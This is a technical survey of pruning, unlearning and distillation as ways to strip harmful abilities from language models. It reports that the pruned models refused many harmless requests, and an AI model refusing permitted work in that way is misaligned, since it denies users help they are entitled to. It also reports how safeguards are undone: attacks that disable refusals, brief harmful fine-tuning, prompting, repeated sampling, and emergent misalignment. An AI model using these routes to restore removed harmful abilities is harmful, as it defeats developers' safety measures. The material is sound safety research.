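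A developer might get a cleaner separation by training for it from the start. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) did this with a mixture-of-experts model of 14 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each token can go to any expert, and the experts often specialise in superficial features such as prepositions or punctuation. Wang and colleagues instead routed all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. Since most documents are about one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics, without anyone labelling the documents.

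The complete new model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data. When each kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, the new model lost about one percentage point on questions about that subject, while the ordinary one lost more than ten.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this structure to switch off subjects with a risk of misuse, such as parts of biomedicine. They measured how well a group of experts handled its own subject, but did not test how much the model still knew about a subject after losing the experts for it. Some of that knowledge could survive in the attention layers and in one expert that processes every token, since both stay in the model when a developer removes any other experts.

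## Pruning the weights behind one harmful ability

To remove one unwanted ability from an otherwise general model, a developer needs one set of examples of that ability and another of the abilities to preserve. The developer scores every neuron or weight on both sets, then prunes those that matter for the first set but not for the second. The second set shows which neurons other tasks rely on. Michaud and colleagues could not tell this from scores on Python alone.

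### An early attempt on programming

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming, a powerful skill that is fairly safe to study. For each neuron they calculated

score = average activity on code / average activity on general text

where activity is the size of the neuron's output, ignoring its sign. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text, while another averages 3 on code and 2 on general text. The second neuron is more active on code, but it scores only 1.5 against the first neuron's 3. Pruning therefore removes the first neuron and spares the second, which general text also needs.

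The researchers removed the top-scoring 2 per cent of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, recalculated the scores and repeated this up to 50 times. They tested four families of language models (OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa), with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how often each pruned model predicted a token correctly.

When pruning reduced OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code by about 35 per cent, its accuracy on general text fell by 5 per cent. When accuracy on code fell by 80 per cent, accuracy on general text fell by 20 per cent. The two losses grew together fairly smoothly, so a developer could not remove nearly all of the programming ability and keep the rest of the model intact. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Abilities were also harder to separate in Pythia models than in the others, perhaps because Pythia's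 training did not use dropout, a technique that randomly switches neurons off and may push them to specialise.

Toxic language was much easier to remove. In GPT-2 Large, pruning 6.5 per cent of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, with only a small rise in perplexity. In Llama-2-7B, pruning 0.5 per cent of the neurons cut it from 1.5 per cent to zero, while the MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. A second cut of the same size could reduce the MMLU score to zero, apparently because it removed a few neurons that the whole model depended on. Still, light pruning could change how these models wrote with far less damage to their other abilities than removing a skill caused.

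Pochinkov and Schoots expected their method to erase abilities and not just hide them, but they did not test whether the pruned models could relearn those abilities because retraining took too many resources. They also did not know whether the models had lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

### Scoring individual weights

Orgad and colleagues made a much finer cut by scoring single weights. They began with harmful requests and harmful answers to them, and defined the loss on each answer as

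L = −log(probability of the answer, given the request)

They then gave each weight w the score

score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

averaged over the examples. This is the same product that Michaud and colleagues used, but with its sign kept. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −score(w). If w is 0.5 and ∂L/∂w is −0.2, for example, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises L by about 0.1. That makes the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely. A weight with a score of +0.1 has the opposite effect, because it holds the harmful answer back. Ignoring the sign would put both weights on the list for removal.

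For the abilities to preserve, they used ordinary instructions and answers. Here they did ignore the sign, in order to protect every weight with a large influence in either direction. The final selection is a set difference:

weights to prune = (top q for harmful answers) − (top p for ordinary answers)

A larger q removes more weights, and a larger p protects more. Orgad and colleagues tried many combinations of q and p and chose the one that kept the most accuracy on trivia questions while bringing harmful answers below a set level.

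For Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates for removal were 0.004 per cent of the weights (q), or roughly 320,000, and the protected weights were 0.07 per cent (p), or roughly 5.6 million. The method removed only the candidates that were not protected, at most about 80,000 weights. Most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers must therefore have mattered for ordinary answers too.

### How much harmful behaviour disappeared

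Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested the models with attacks that defeat refusals. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and only answers that complied and gave specific, relevant information scored high.

On requests from the same collection as the pruning examples, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the smaller Qwen model's fell from 0.17 to zero. Both models lost four percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions and four or five on a set of reasoning tests. These losses are modest, though not negligible for a cut of this size.

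Pruning was less effective in a harder test that used a separate collection of requests and disabled the models' refusals more thoroughly. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would have overestimated how much of the harmful ability pruning had removed.

Pruning also reduced scores under five other kinds of attack, by between 32 and more than 99 per cent. The smallest reduction came after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals as a side effect. After this fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model scored 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it. Many companies fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, so this weakness could matter even when nobody intends harm.

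### One cut for many harms

Orgad and colleagues also chose which weights to prune using only one category of harm and tested the model on another, after removing examples that belonged to both. Pruning based on malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Pruning based on the other categories also reduced harms outside the category used. The weights chosen for different harms overlapped much more with each other than with those chosen for trivia questions.

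This lets a developer reduce many harms with examples of only one. But it also suggests that the pruning does not remove knowledge of malware. Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different knowledge, so pruning that impairs both has probably damaged something they share, such as a step in producing any answer of the kind the model has learned to refuse.

Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Pruning the weights linked to such advice before fine-tuning substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour, usually even when the pruning examples and the fine-tuning data covered different subjects. The pruned models still learned to give the bad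 advice as readily as unpruned ones. Pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests had only an occasional and much smaller effect on emergent misalignment, so removing one kind of bad behaviour can leave the other in place.

### Safety training makes the cut possible

Targeted pruning worked much better on models that had been through safety training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues achieved without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than five percentage points. They ran the test in the last column, which also disabled refusals, only on models trained to follow instructions.

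| Model | Reduction under attack | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained only | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
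| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The developers of OLMo released a copy from each stage of training, so the bottom four rows follow one model as it developed. Pruning appeared to work well after the model had learned to imitate example answers, but most of the effect vanished once refusals were disabled, because pruning had mainly made the model refuse more often. After preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, most of the reduction remained even with refusals disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without specific safety training, resembles OLMo at the earlier stage.

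Two pretrained Qwen models are exceptions, with reductions of over 93 per cent. They refused 40 to 48 per cent of harmful requests before any instruction training, probably because their pretraining text contained examples of refusals.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a compact set. They add that it would take a controlled experiment to show which part of the training does this, because the stages of OLMo differ in more than one way. If they are right, the method can help only with behaviour that a developer has already trained the model to avoid. It would do little for unforeseen harms, or for the pretrained versions that many developers release alongside their finished models.

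### The cost in refusals

Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can miss damage to a model's answers on harmless subjects close to forbidden ones. Models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as how to trade on inside information, so Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless financial questions. Llama refused 2.3 per cent of them before pruning and 70.1 per cent after. The Qwen models seldom refused, but after pruning they began to apologise before answering, in 73 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 46 per cent for the larger.

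Si, Li and colleagues (*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, 2026) found a similar drawback with a different method. Like Pochinkov and Schoots, they use a ratio as their score, but they score single weights and compare unsafe answers with safe ones. They prune a tenth of one weight matrix at a time until they have removed 3 per cent of all the model's parameters. At each step, they keep the five best partly pruned versions, favouring those with a high loss on unsafe answers and a low loss on safe ones. This search is close to an evolutionary search with a penalty for harmful behaviour in its fitness score.

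On Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8 to 1.2 per cent. But the model refused 46 per cent of a set of harmless requests, up from 22.7 per cent, and the quality of its ordinary answers fell from 8.07 to 7.13 on a ten-point scale. Automated attacks that had succeeded about half the time on the original model still succeeded up to 22 per cent of the time. On Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, unsafe answers fell from 24.2 to 4.3 per cent and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7 to 25.3 per cent.

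Further training, which neither study tried, could perhaps undo some of the excess refusal, but it might also bring back some of the harmful answers.

### Producing harmful answers and holding the knowledge

Orgad and colleagues tested how well pruned models still understood harm by asking them to recognise harmful requests and explain what made them harmful. The models often refused, so the tests had to get past the refusals first. Llama then recognised every harmful request and the smaller Qwen model recognised 90 per cent. On a five-point scale, the quality of their explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. However, Llama labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent before pruning.

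Si and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Their pruned Mistral model predicted the text of unsafe requests as well as the original did, which suggests that it still understood them. But it was much less likely to begin its reply with unsafe text and more likely to begin with a refusal.

Explaining why malware is dangerous takes far less knowledge than writing it, so these results alone do not prove that the detailed knowledge survived. Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. The models partly recovered after training on only 30 harmful examples, which could hardly have taught them the facts about malware, fraud and physical harm that harmful answers require.

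How much of the ability returned depends on the measure. In examples that Orgad and colleagues print, the automatic judge often scored the pruned models' restored answers not far below those of unpruned models with the same training. A second judge rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The unpruned models' median score was 9 out of 10, while the pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4. The pruned models' answers often had the right form but little content. For instance, when asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned Llama described its features in detail, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description.

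The recovery was incomplete, but 30 examples is very little training. Someone with the weights could use thousands, and Orgad and colleagues did not test how much of the ability that would restore. They present pruning as a way to study how models work, not as a safeguard ready for use.

If the knowledge remains, a developer might try to prune it instead. Orgad and colleagues tried this with general factual knowledge by applying the same procedure to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, pruning enough to reduce factual accuracy also reduced the ability to produce harmful answers, roughly in proportion. They could not find a set of weights used almost only for factual recall. In Llama, they also could not isolate the ability to recognize harmful requests, because trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed along with it.

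Reasoning also seems hard to separate from other abilities. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied how to preserve reasoning while pruning four small models. Mishra could not reliably distinguish the parts that appeared to matter specifically for reasoning from those that mattered in general, and protecting the supposedly reasoning-specific parts worked worse than protecting the generally important ones.

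Mishra also found that the effects of single neurons were too small to measure. In one model, Mishra ranked the neurons twice, using different halves of the calibration data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78. A high score for one neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron holds a particular skill. This is consistent with the results of Orgad and colleagues, who removed tens of thousands of weights together and measured the combined effect.

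Help with a biological weapon would consist largely of facts and technical reasoning, which the experiments failed to isolate. However, the trivia questions covered facts of every kind, and a narrow body of knowledge might be easier to separate. Programming was partly separable in OPT-6.7B. But skills tend to be spread across a network, and a concept can return in other neurons after pruning, so even if pruning removed a harmful ability, researchers would still need to test whether the model could relearn it.

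### Why size had little to do with it

Setting 0.001 per cent or less of a model's weights to zero barely changes its size, and the zeros are scattered across the network. Orgad and colleagues looked for a block of neighbouring layers that could account for the effect but did not find one as small as a quarter of the network in any model, so removing a few whole layers would not achieve the same result.

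Two further tests showed that the effect came from the choice of weights rather than their number. Removing equally many weights of similar magnitude at random from the same parts of the network did not noticeably change harmful answers or ordinary performance. Removing the next weights in the ranking instead of the chosen ones reduced harmful answers by less, especially in the Qwen models.

Si and colleagues removed a larger share, but their results support the same conclusion. When they used their scores to remove 3 per cent of every part of Mistral-7B in a single pass, 11.2 per cent of answers remained unsafe and the quality of ordinary answers fell from 8.07 to 2.70. Removing the same share step by step from the parts most involved in unsafe answers left fewer answers unsafe and did far less damage to the quality of ordinary ones. The resulting model was about as fast as the original,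 taking 69.9 milliseconds compared with 70.4.

Small models may be worse candidates for this kind of pruning. Orgad and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and could not separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion model they could do so only with a significant loss of ordinary abilities, and separation worked best in the 14- and 32-billion models. All four were trained at their final size, so a large model cut down to 1.5 billion parameters might behave differently. A developer who wants both a smaller model and targeted pruning would have to test whether the pruning still works after shrinking and recovery training.

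## How lost abilities come back after pruning

People can often get a pruned model to do things it seemed to have lost. The easiest way is to ask the same question several times, and the next easiest is to put an example in the prompt. Anyone who can use the model can try both. Retraining takes more work and usually requires the weights. Its results are also harder to interpret, because the model may have relearned the ability from scratch from the training data.

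### Asking more than once

Wen and colleagues set half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to zero. They gave it 100 questions in each of nine languages, with a passage to read before each question. For each question, they compared the model's first-choice answer, produced by greedy decoding, with ten sampled answers.

| | Original model | Half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|
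| First-choice answer correct | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Correct answer among ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered first-choice accuracy by nine points but hardly changed how often a correct answer appeared among the model's samples. When the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer wrote it unaided, the first token of that answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. The median rank was 17 for questions the original model had already failed.

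Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The first token of the expected answer ranked third among the pruned model's predictions. The pruned model's answer is vaguer but true. Wen and colleagues scored answers by checking for the expected text, so part of the measured loss may be a loss of precision.

With ten samples, the pruned model correctly answered 31.4 per cent of the questions it had failed at first, while the original model recovered 19.5 per cent of its own failures. The failures that pruning added were therefore easier to reverse than the original model's. However, each question came with a passage to read, so the test measured the ability to find and write an answer more than the ability to recall facts from training. Advice on weapons would depend much more on recall.

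Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, used harder problems and far more attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has answered a problem n times and c of the answers are correct, the chance that k answers drawn from these include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers out of ten, a single attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but five attempts include a success with probability 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. Averaging this over all the problems gives the coverage.

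Song and Zheng removed half the experts from two mixture-of-experts models and did no recovery training. Averaged over two mathematics tests and two programming tests, Qwen3.6-35B kept 92.8 per cent of its single-attempt accuracy and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 75.8 per cent. With 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem, both models kept all of their original coverage, which is the share of problems solved at least once.

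Heavier pruning made correct answers much harder to find. The table shows Qwen3.6-35B's results on the 30 problems of the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The last two columns show what it took to reach 90 per cent of the original model's coverage.

| Experts removed | Problems solved within 2,048 attempts | Attempts needed per problem | Text generated, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
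| None | 29 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 27 | 1,319 | 59.6 |

Some of the 27 problems in the last row may have been solved by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve a given problem at least once in 2,048 attempts about 87 per cent of the time. Guessing cannot explain the result in the middle row, because that model was right in 64 per cent of single attempts.

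Repeated sampling also requires someone to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. The researchers had answer keys and automatic tests, which a real user often lacks. An attacker trying to break into a piece of software can test each suggestion on a copy and keep whatever works. But someone who asks for a weapon recipe and gets ten different ones may be unable to pick the right one without the expertise they wanted from the model. Repeated sampling is therefore a greater concern for cyberattacks than for weapons that are hard to test.

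### Putting an example in the prompt

Wen and colleagues also tried adding one solved question to the prompt, in the same language as the test question. The table shows how many percentage points lower the pruned model's accuracy was than the original's when both models got the same prompt.

| Language | Gap without an example | Gap with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
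| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The example came from outside the test, so it could not have revealed the answers. But it showed the model what kind of answer to write, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. Either way, a user could recover the lost performance with a few extra lines of text.

Prompting can also undo some forms of unlearning, the deliberate removal of chosen knowledge from a model. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) studied two unlearning methods on questions about hazardous subjects. Putting five examples in the prompt, or rewording the question in simple ways, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

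Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, used prompts to test whether compression makes a model forget knowledge or only displaces it. They reasoned that a better prompt could restore displaced knowledge, but forgotten knowledge would require retraining. They compressed two models with about seven billion parameters each, either by removing half the weights or by storing the weights at lower precision. Prompts did about as well as retraining with a small set of added weights, and somewhat better on factual questions. They concluded that the knowledge was displaced.

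The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations well. The prompts were lists of numbers rather than text, and the researchers had trained them on about 41 million tokens, so training could have put new information into the prompts too. The gains were also small, averaging 0.37 per cent for the pruned models and about 1 per cent for the low-precision ones. Perhaps neither method could restore most of what these models had lost through pruning.

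### Answers that do not come back

Pruning does seem to destroy some abilities. Ten samples recovered 59 per cent of the answers that the pruned Qwen3-8B first got wrong in Swahili, but only 12 per cent in Bengali and Telugu. Wen and colleagues suggest that pruning may have destroyed more of what the model needed for languages that its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, handles badly.

The effect of pruning also depended on model size. Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In the smaller ones, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell at least as much as accuracy on written answers, so the models could no longer pick out many of the answers they had stopped producing. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models lost at most 2 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that larger models store the same information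 in several places, though they did not test this. Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, behaved like the larger Qwen models, so size does not fully explain the difference. But if the pattern generally holds, lost abilities will be easiest to recover in the large models that are most likely to be dangerous.

The kind of pruning also makes a large difference. Song and Zheng pruned neurons in Qwen3.6-35B and GLM-4.7-Flash until the models were about as small as the versions with half the experts removed. Even with hundreds or thousands of attempts, coverage fell to 48 per cent of the original for Qwen and 19 per cent for GLM. Removing half the layers left 9 and 5 per cent. Pruning experts does less damage partly because each token still passes through as many experts as before, so the model does almost as much computation on it.

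Song and Zheng also checked whether pruning made every problem harder by the same factor. If it had, Qwen3.6-35B with 40 per cent of its neurons removed should still have solved 92.1 per cent of the AIME problems at least once, given the fall in its single-attempt accuracy, but it solved only 63.3 per cent. Pruning had made some problems harder by a much larger factor than others, and the model did not solve those even with more sampling, within the limits of the experiment.

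A model can also spend more computation on one long answer instead of many separate ones. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that the benefit of longer reasoning, tested with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens, breaks down after only a few layers are removed. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, removed individual weights instead. Their two pruned models still benefited from extra reasoning and sometimes did better than the originals. A safety test of a pruned model should therefore allow long answers as well as many attempts.

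### Retraining

Very brief training can rescue a model that has stopped working altogether. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) removed the smallest weights from four models. They then added new weights, about 0.1 per cent of each model's total, and trained only these for 200 steps. They used 256 passages from the web, each cut to 128 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens in all. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better).

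| Model | Weights removed | Original | After pruning | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 11.8 | 920.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 26.7 | 148.2 | 43.2 |
| Phi-2 | 50% | 20.7 | 55.8 | 31.7 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 30% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 22.0 |

A perplexity of 920.6 means that the model was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 921 equally likely options. Two minutes of training on one graphics processor reduced the perplexity to about 24, which is still twice the original figure. Nema and colleagues call this a 97 per cent reduction. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the model regained about 83 per cent of what it had lost.

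In the main experiment, the pruned models learned to imitate the originals. Nema and colleagues also trained them on the text alone, and this worked about as well. Someone can therefore repair a pruned model without a copy of the original.

These results don't show whether the models regained any specialised knowledge, because perplexity is a weak guide to particular abilities. Nema and colleagues found that compressed models with a perplexity below 22 kept over 97 per cent of their average accuracy on four standard tests, but the repaired Qwen2.5-7B falls just outside that range.

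*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* reports tests of particular skills in three models that answer questions about images. The researchers pruned attention heads and neurons in the language part of each model, then retrained it on the same datasets its developers had originally used to teach it this task. The table shows each model's average score on nine tests as a share of its original score.

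| Model | Parameters removed | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 45% | 32% | 84% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 60% | 7% | 78% |
| Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B | 45% | 41% | 86% |
| Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B | 60% | 7% | 79% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 45% | 47% | 90% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 60% | 15% | 84% |

Much of this recovery was probably a return to giving usable answers. On one test of yes-or-no questions, LLaVA scored 3.9 after the 60 per cent cut. Guessing would earn about 50, so the model must have been producing something other than yes or no. Retraining raised the score to 84.1, close to the original 87.0. On MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge in many subjects, retraining raised the score only from 23.3 to 27.7, compared with 35.1 before pruning. If guessing earns about 25, the retrained model had regained only about a quarter of its original above-chance score, so the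 average of 78 per cent overstates how much knowledge it had.

After cuts of up to 45 per cent, models retrained on just 5 per cent of the training data achieved over 90 per cent of the performance they reached with all of it. The researchers restored over 95 per cent of the original performance after a 15 per cent cut by training only the projector, a small component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. After a 60 per cent cut, training the projector alone restored 60 to 80 per cent, but the models needed more data to recover fully.

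The researchers conclude that retraining a lightly pruned model mostly realigns parts that still work, while a heavily pruned model has to learn the task again. This is plausible, but the amount of data needed does not prove it. A damaged ability might take a lot of data to repair even if much of it survived, and the retraining data contained what the models needed to learn the task from scratch.

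### Where a removed concept goes

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where in a model an ability reappears after pruning. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names than to other words, and removed the top half.

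They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the original training data, it was back at 0.915.

Before pruning, the neurons that responded most strongly to place names were concentrated in the last layers, but after retraining, such neurons were most common in a layer closer to the middle. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it responded to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Palestinian", and it later responded strongly to "Bronze" again. A developer who removes the neurons behind a dangerous ability therefore cannot expect the remaining ones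 to keep their old roles if somebody retrains the model.

The choice of neurons mattered less than the DistilBERT result suggests. In another small model, DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking selected neurons that responded to place names, but the model evidently did not depend on them much for this task.

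DistilBERT's fast recovery is also only weak evidence that its ability to find names survived pruning. Lo and colleagues had originally taught it this ability with only three passes through the same data, so two passes after pruning might have been enough to teach it again, using whatever general knowledge of language remained.

### Telling survival from fresh learning

A relearning test separates these explanations by giving the same retraining to a control, a model that never had the ability. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of written questions correctly. Pruning lowers its score to 10 per cent, and retraining raises it to 60. Here are two possible results for a control of the same size that also starts at 10 per cent:

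| | Pruned model after retraining | Control after the same training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fresh learning | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Mostly survival | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

In the top row, the training data alone can account for almost all of the pruned model's recovery. In the bottom row, the control learned very little from the same data, so most of the pruned model's recovery must come from something that survived pruning. The pruned model scored 60 per cent in both rows, so its score alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

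The difference between the pruned model and the control only roughly measures how much of the ability survived pruning, because with enough training the control will catch up even if the pruned model had kept all of it. So it is better to compare the two models several times during training, especially early on.

The control must also resemble the pruned model in everything except the ability in question. A network with random weights cannot read, so it would learn chemistry much more slowly than a pruned language model, even one that had lost all its chemistry. The pruned model's faster learning would show that it had kept something useful, but that might be only its knowledge of English. A better control would be a language model whose developer had left chemistry out of its training data. Lee and colleagues used a control of this kind, the oracle, in their Korean experiment.

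The retraining studies by Nema and colleagues, Lo and colleagues and the vision-language researchers have no such control. Nema and colleagues did give the same training to unpruned models and found no measurable effect. This shows that the web passages do not by themselves improve scores on the Wikipedia test, but not how fast a model without the ability would learn it. The small amount of text they used is better evidence. 33,000 tokens are too few to teach a language model English from scratch, so most of the Qwen model's ability to predict text must have survived pruning. The same reasoning applies to the 30 harmful examples that partly restored harmful answers after targeted pruning. It is less convincing for the small models of Dhoka and colleagues, which regained tool use after a million tokens of closely matched exercises.

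Xu and colleagues included a control, the network trained from random weights, but it lacked every ability, not just one. The table gives their results for two other ways of removing half the model, again as average accuracy on eight tests.

| What they removed | Pruned model, 50 billion tokens | Random weights, 50 billion | Random weights, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
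| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Control networks trained from random weights reached most of each pruned model's score. With equal training, the pruned models scored higher by 3.7 points when the researchers had removed layers and by 6.5 points when they had removed individual weights, so both had kept something useful, the second more than the first. Controls trained on five times as much text overtook the model that had lost layers, but not the one that had lost individual weights. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surviving individual weights carried knowledge that the extra text did not replace. They also point out that a network with half its connections fixed at zero is hard to train from scratch, which may have lowered the control's score and made the pruned model look better.

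### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test for surviving knowledge without building a second model for every experiment. They object that relearning speed is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how many steps would indicate that the information was still there. Their test works like this:

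1. Collect facts that the model knew before the attempt to remove them, such as the years of historical events, choosing facts that do not help anyone guess one another.
2. Remove all of them from the model.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The model cannot learn the tested facts from retraining, because the retraining data neither contains nor implies them. If the model answers questions about them correctly again, the facts must have stayed in its weights.

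Deeb and Roger tried this on a Llama model with eight billion parameters after three kinds of unlearning. The facts included historical dates, general academic knowledge and hazardous subjects. They calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of the training. For knowledge that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing raises this figure somewhat, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

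The researchers also checked the test on invented facts, a list of random names with random birth years. A model that had never seen the list was retrained on some of the names and reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on the rest, so learning some birth years gave little help with others. The researchers then built a model in which they knew the birth years were hidden. They taught the birth years to the first half of the model's layers, froze that half, and trained the second half to stop giving the answers. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent. Retraining on some of the birth years raised it to 83 per cent on the others.

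The test can still miss surviving knowledge. If a model stored each fact in a different place, restoring some facts might not restore the others. The test can therefore provide strong evidence that the information is still there, but it can't guarantee that the information is gone.

Doshi and Stickland retrained unlearned models on data unrelated to the removed subject, and performance on that subject returned almost to its level before unlearning. The unrelated data could not have taught the models the missing facts, which suggests that unlearning had not erased them.

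Researchers could use these tests on pruned models. They could prune a model until it fails questions about a hazardous subject, retrain it on some of the facts and test it on others. None of the pruning studies above did this. This approach would work best for separate facts. Deeb and Roger point out that it would not work well for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others. To test whether pruning has removed a skill, researchers would still need a control model that had never learned it.

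## Making a removal hard to reverse

Pruned models often recover removed abilities quickly because their remaining weights still hold much of what seemed lost. An unwanted ability is more likely to stay absent if the model's weights never held it. A developer can achieve this by teaching a new network only the wanted abilities or by keeping the unwanted material out of the training data from the start, neither of which requires a smaller network.

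### Old weights and new weights

In their Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the original model relearned Korean quickly even after it had learned to imitate an oracle that knew only English. They also trained a second imitator with the same 100-million-parameter architecture but random starting weights. It trained on the same mixture of English and Korean text until its outputs also nearly matched the oracle's.

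Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At every stage they used the result from the rate that had restored the most ability, because an attacker could also try them all. The imitator that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment gave the same result with models of 300 million parameters, using an oracle that could add and subtract but had never learned to multiply or divide.

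The two imitators had trained on the same text and behaved almost identically, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The new network also trained on Korean text, but it learned to reproduce the oracle's predictions about that text. Because the oracle could not process Korean, its predictions carried little information about the language. Both imitators had the same number of parameters, so the protection came entirely from the new weights, not from a smaller size.

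### Unlearning before distillation

A developer who already had an oracle could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with something easier to make, a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. They tried three methods. One, called gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

loss on wanted material − loss on unwanted material

so that its predictions get worse on the unwanted material and stay good on the rest. Another pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability whenever it reads unwanted material. The third scrambles the network's internal activity on that material.

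These unlearning methods need little training and can appear to work well. The equal-probability method cut accuracy in multiplication and division from 86.8 to 1.3 per cent, while accuracy in addition and subtraction fell from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. But the models recovered the lost skills after a little retraining.

Lee and colleagues then used each unlearned model as the teacher for a new network with random weights. These students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. Distillation can preserve a removal only as well as the teacher has carried it out, and the protection was weakest for arithmetic with the scrambling method. That teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on the others had dropped to 62 per cent.

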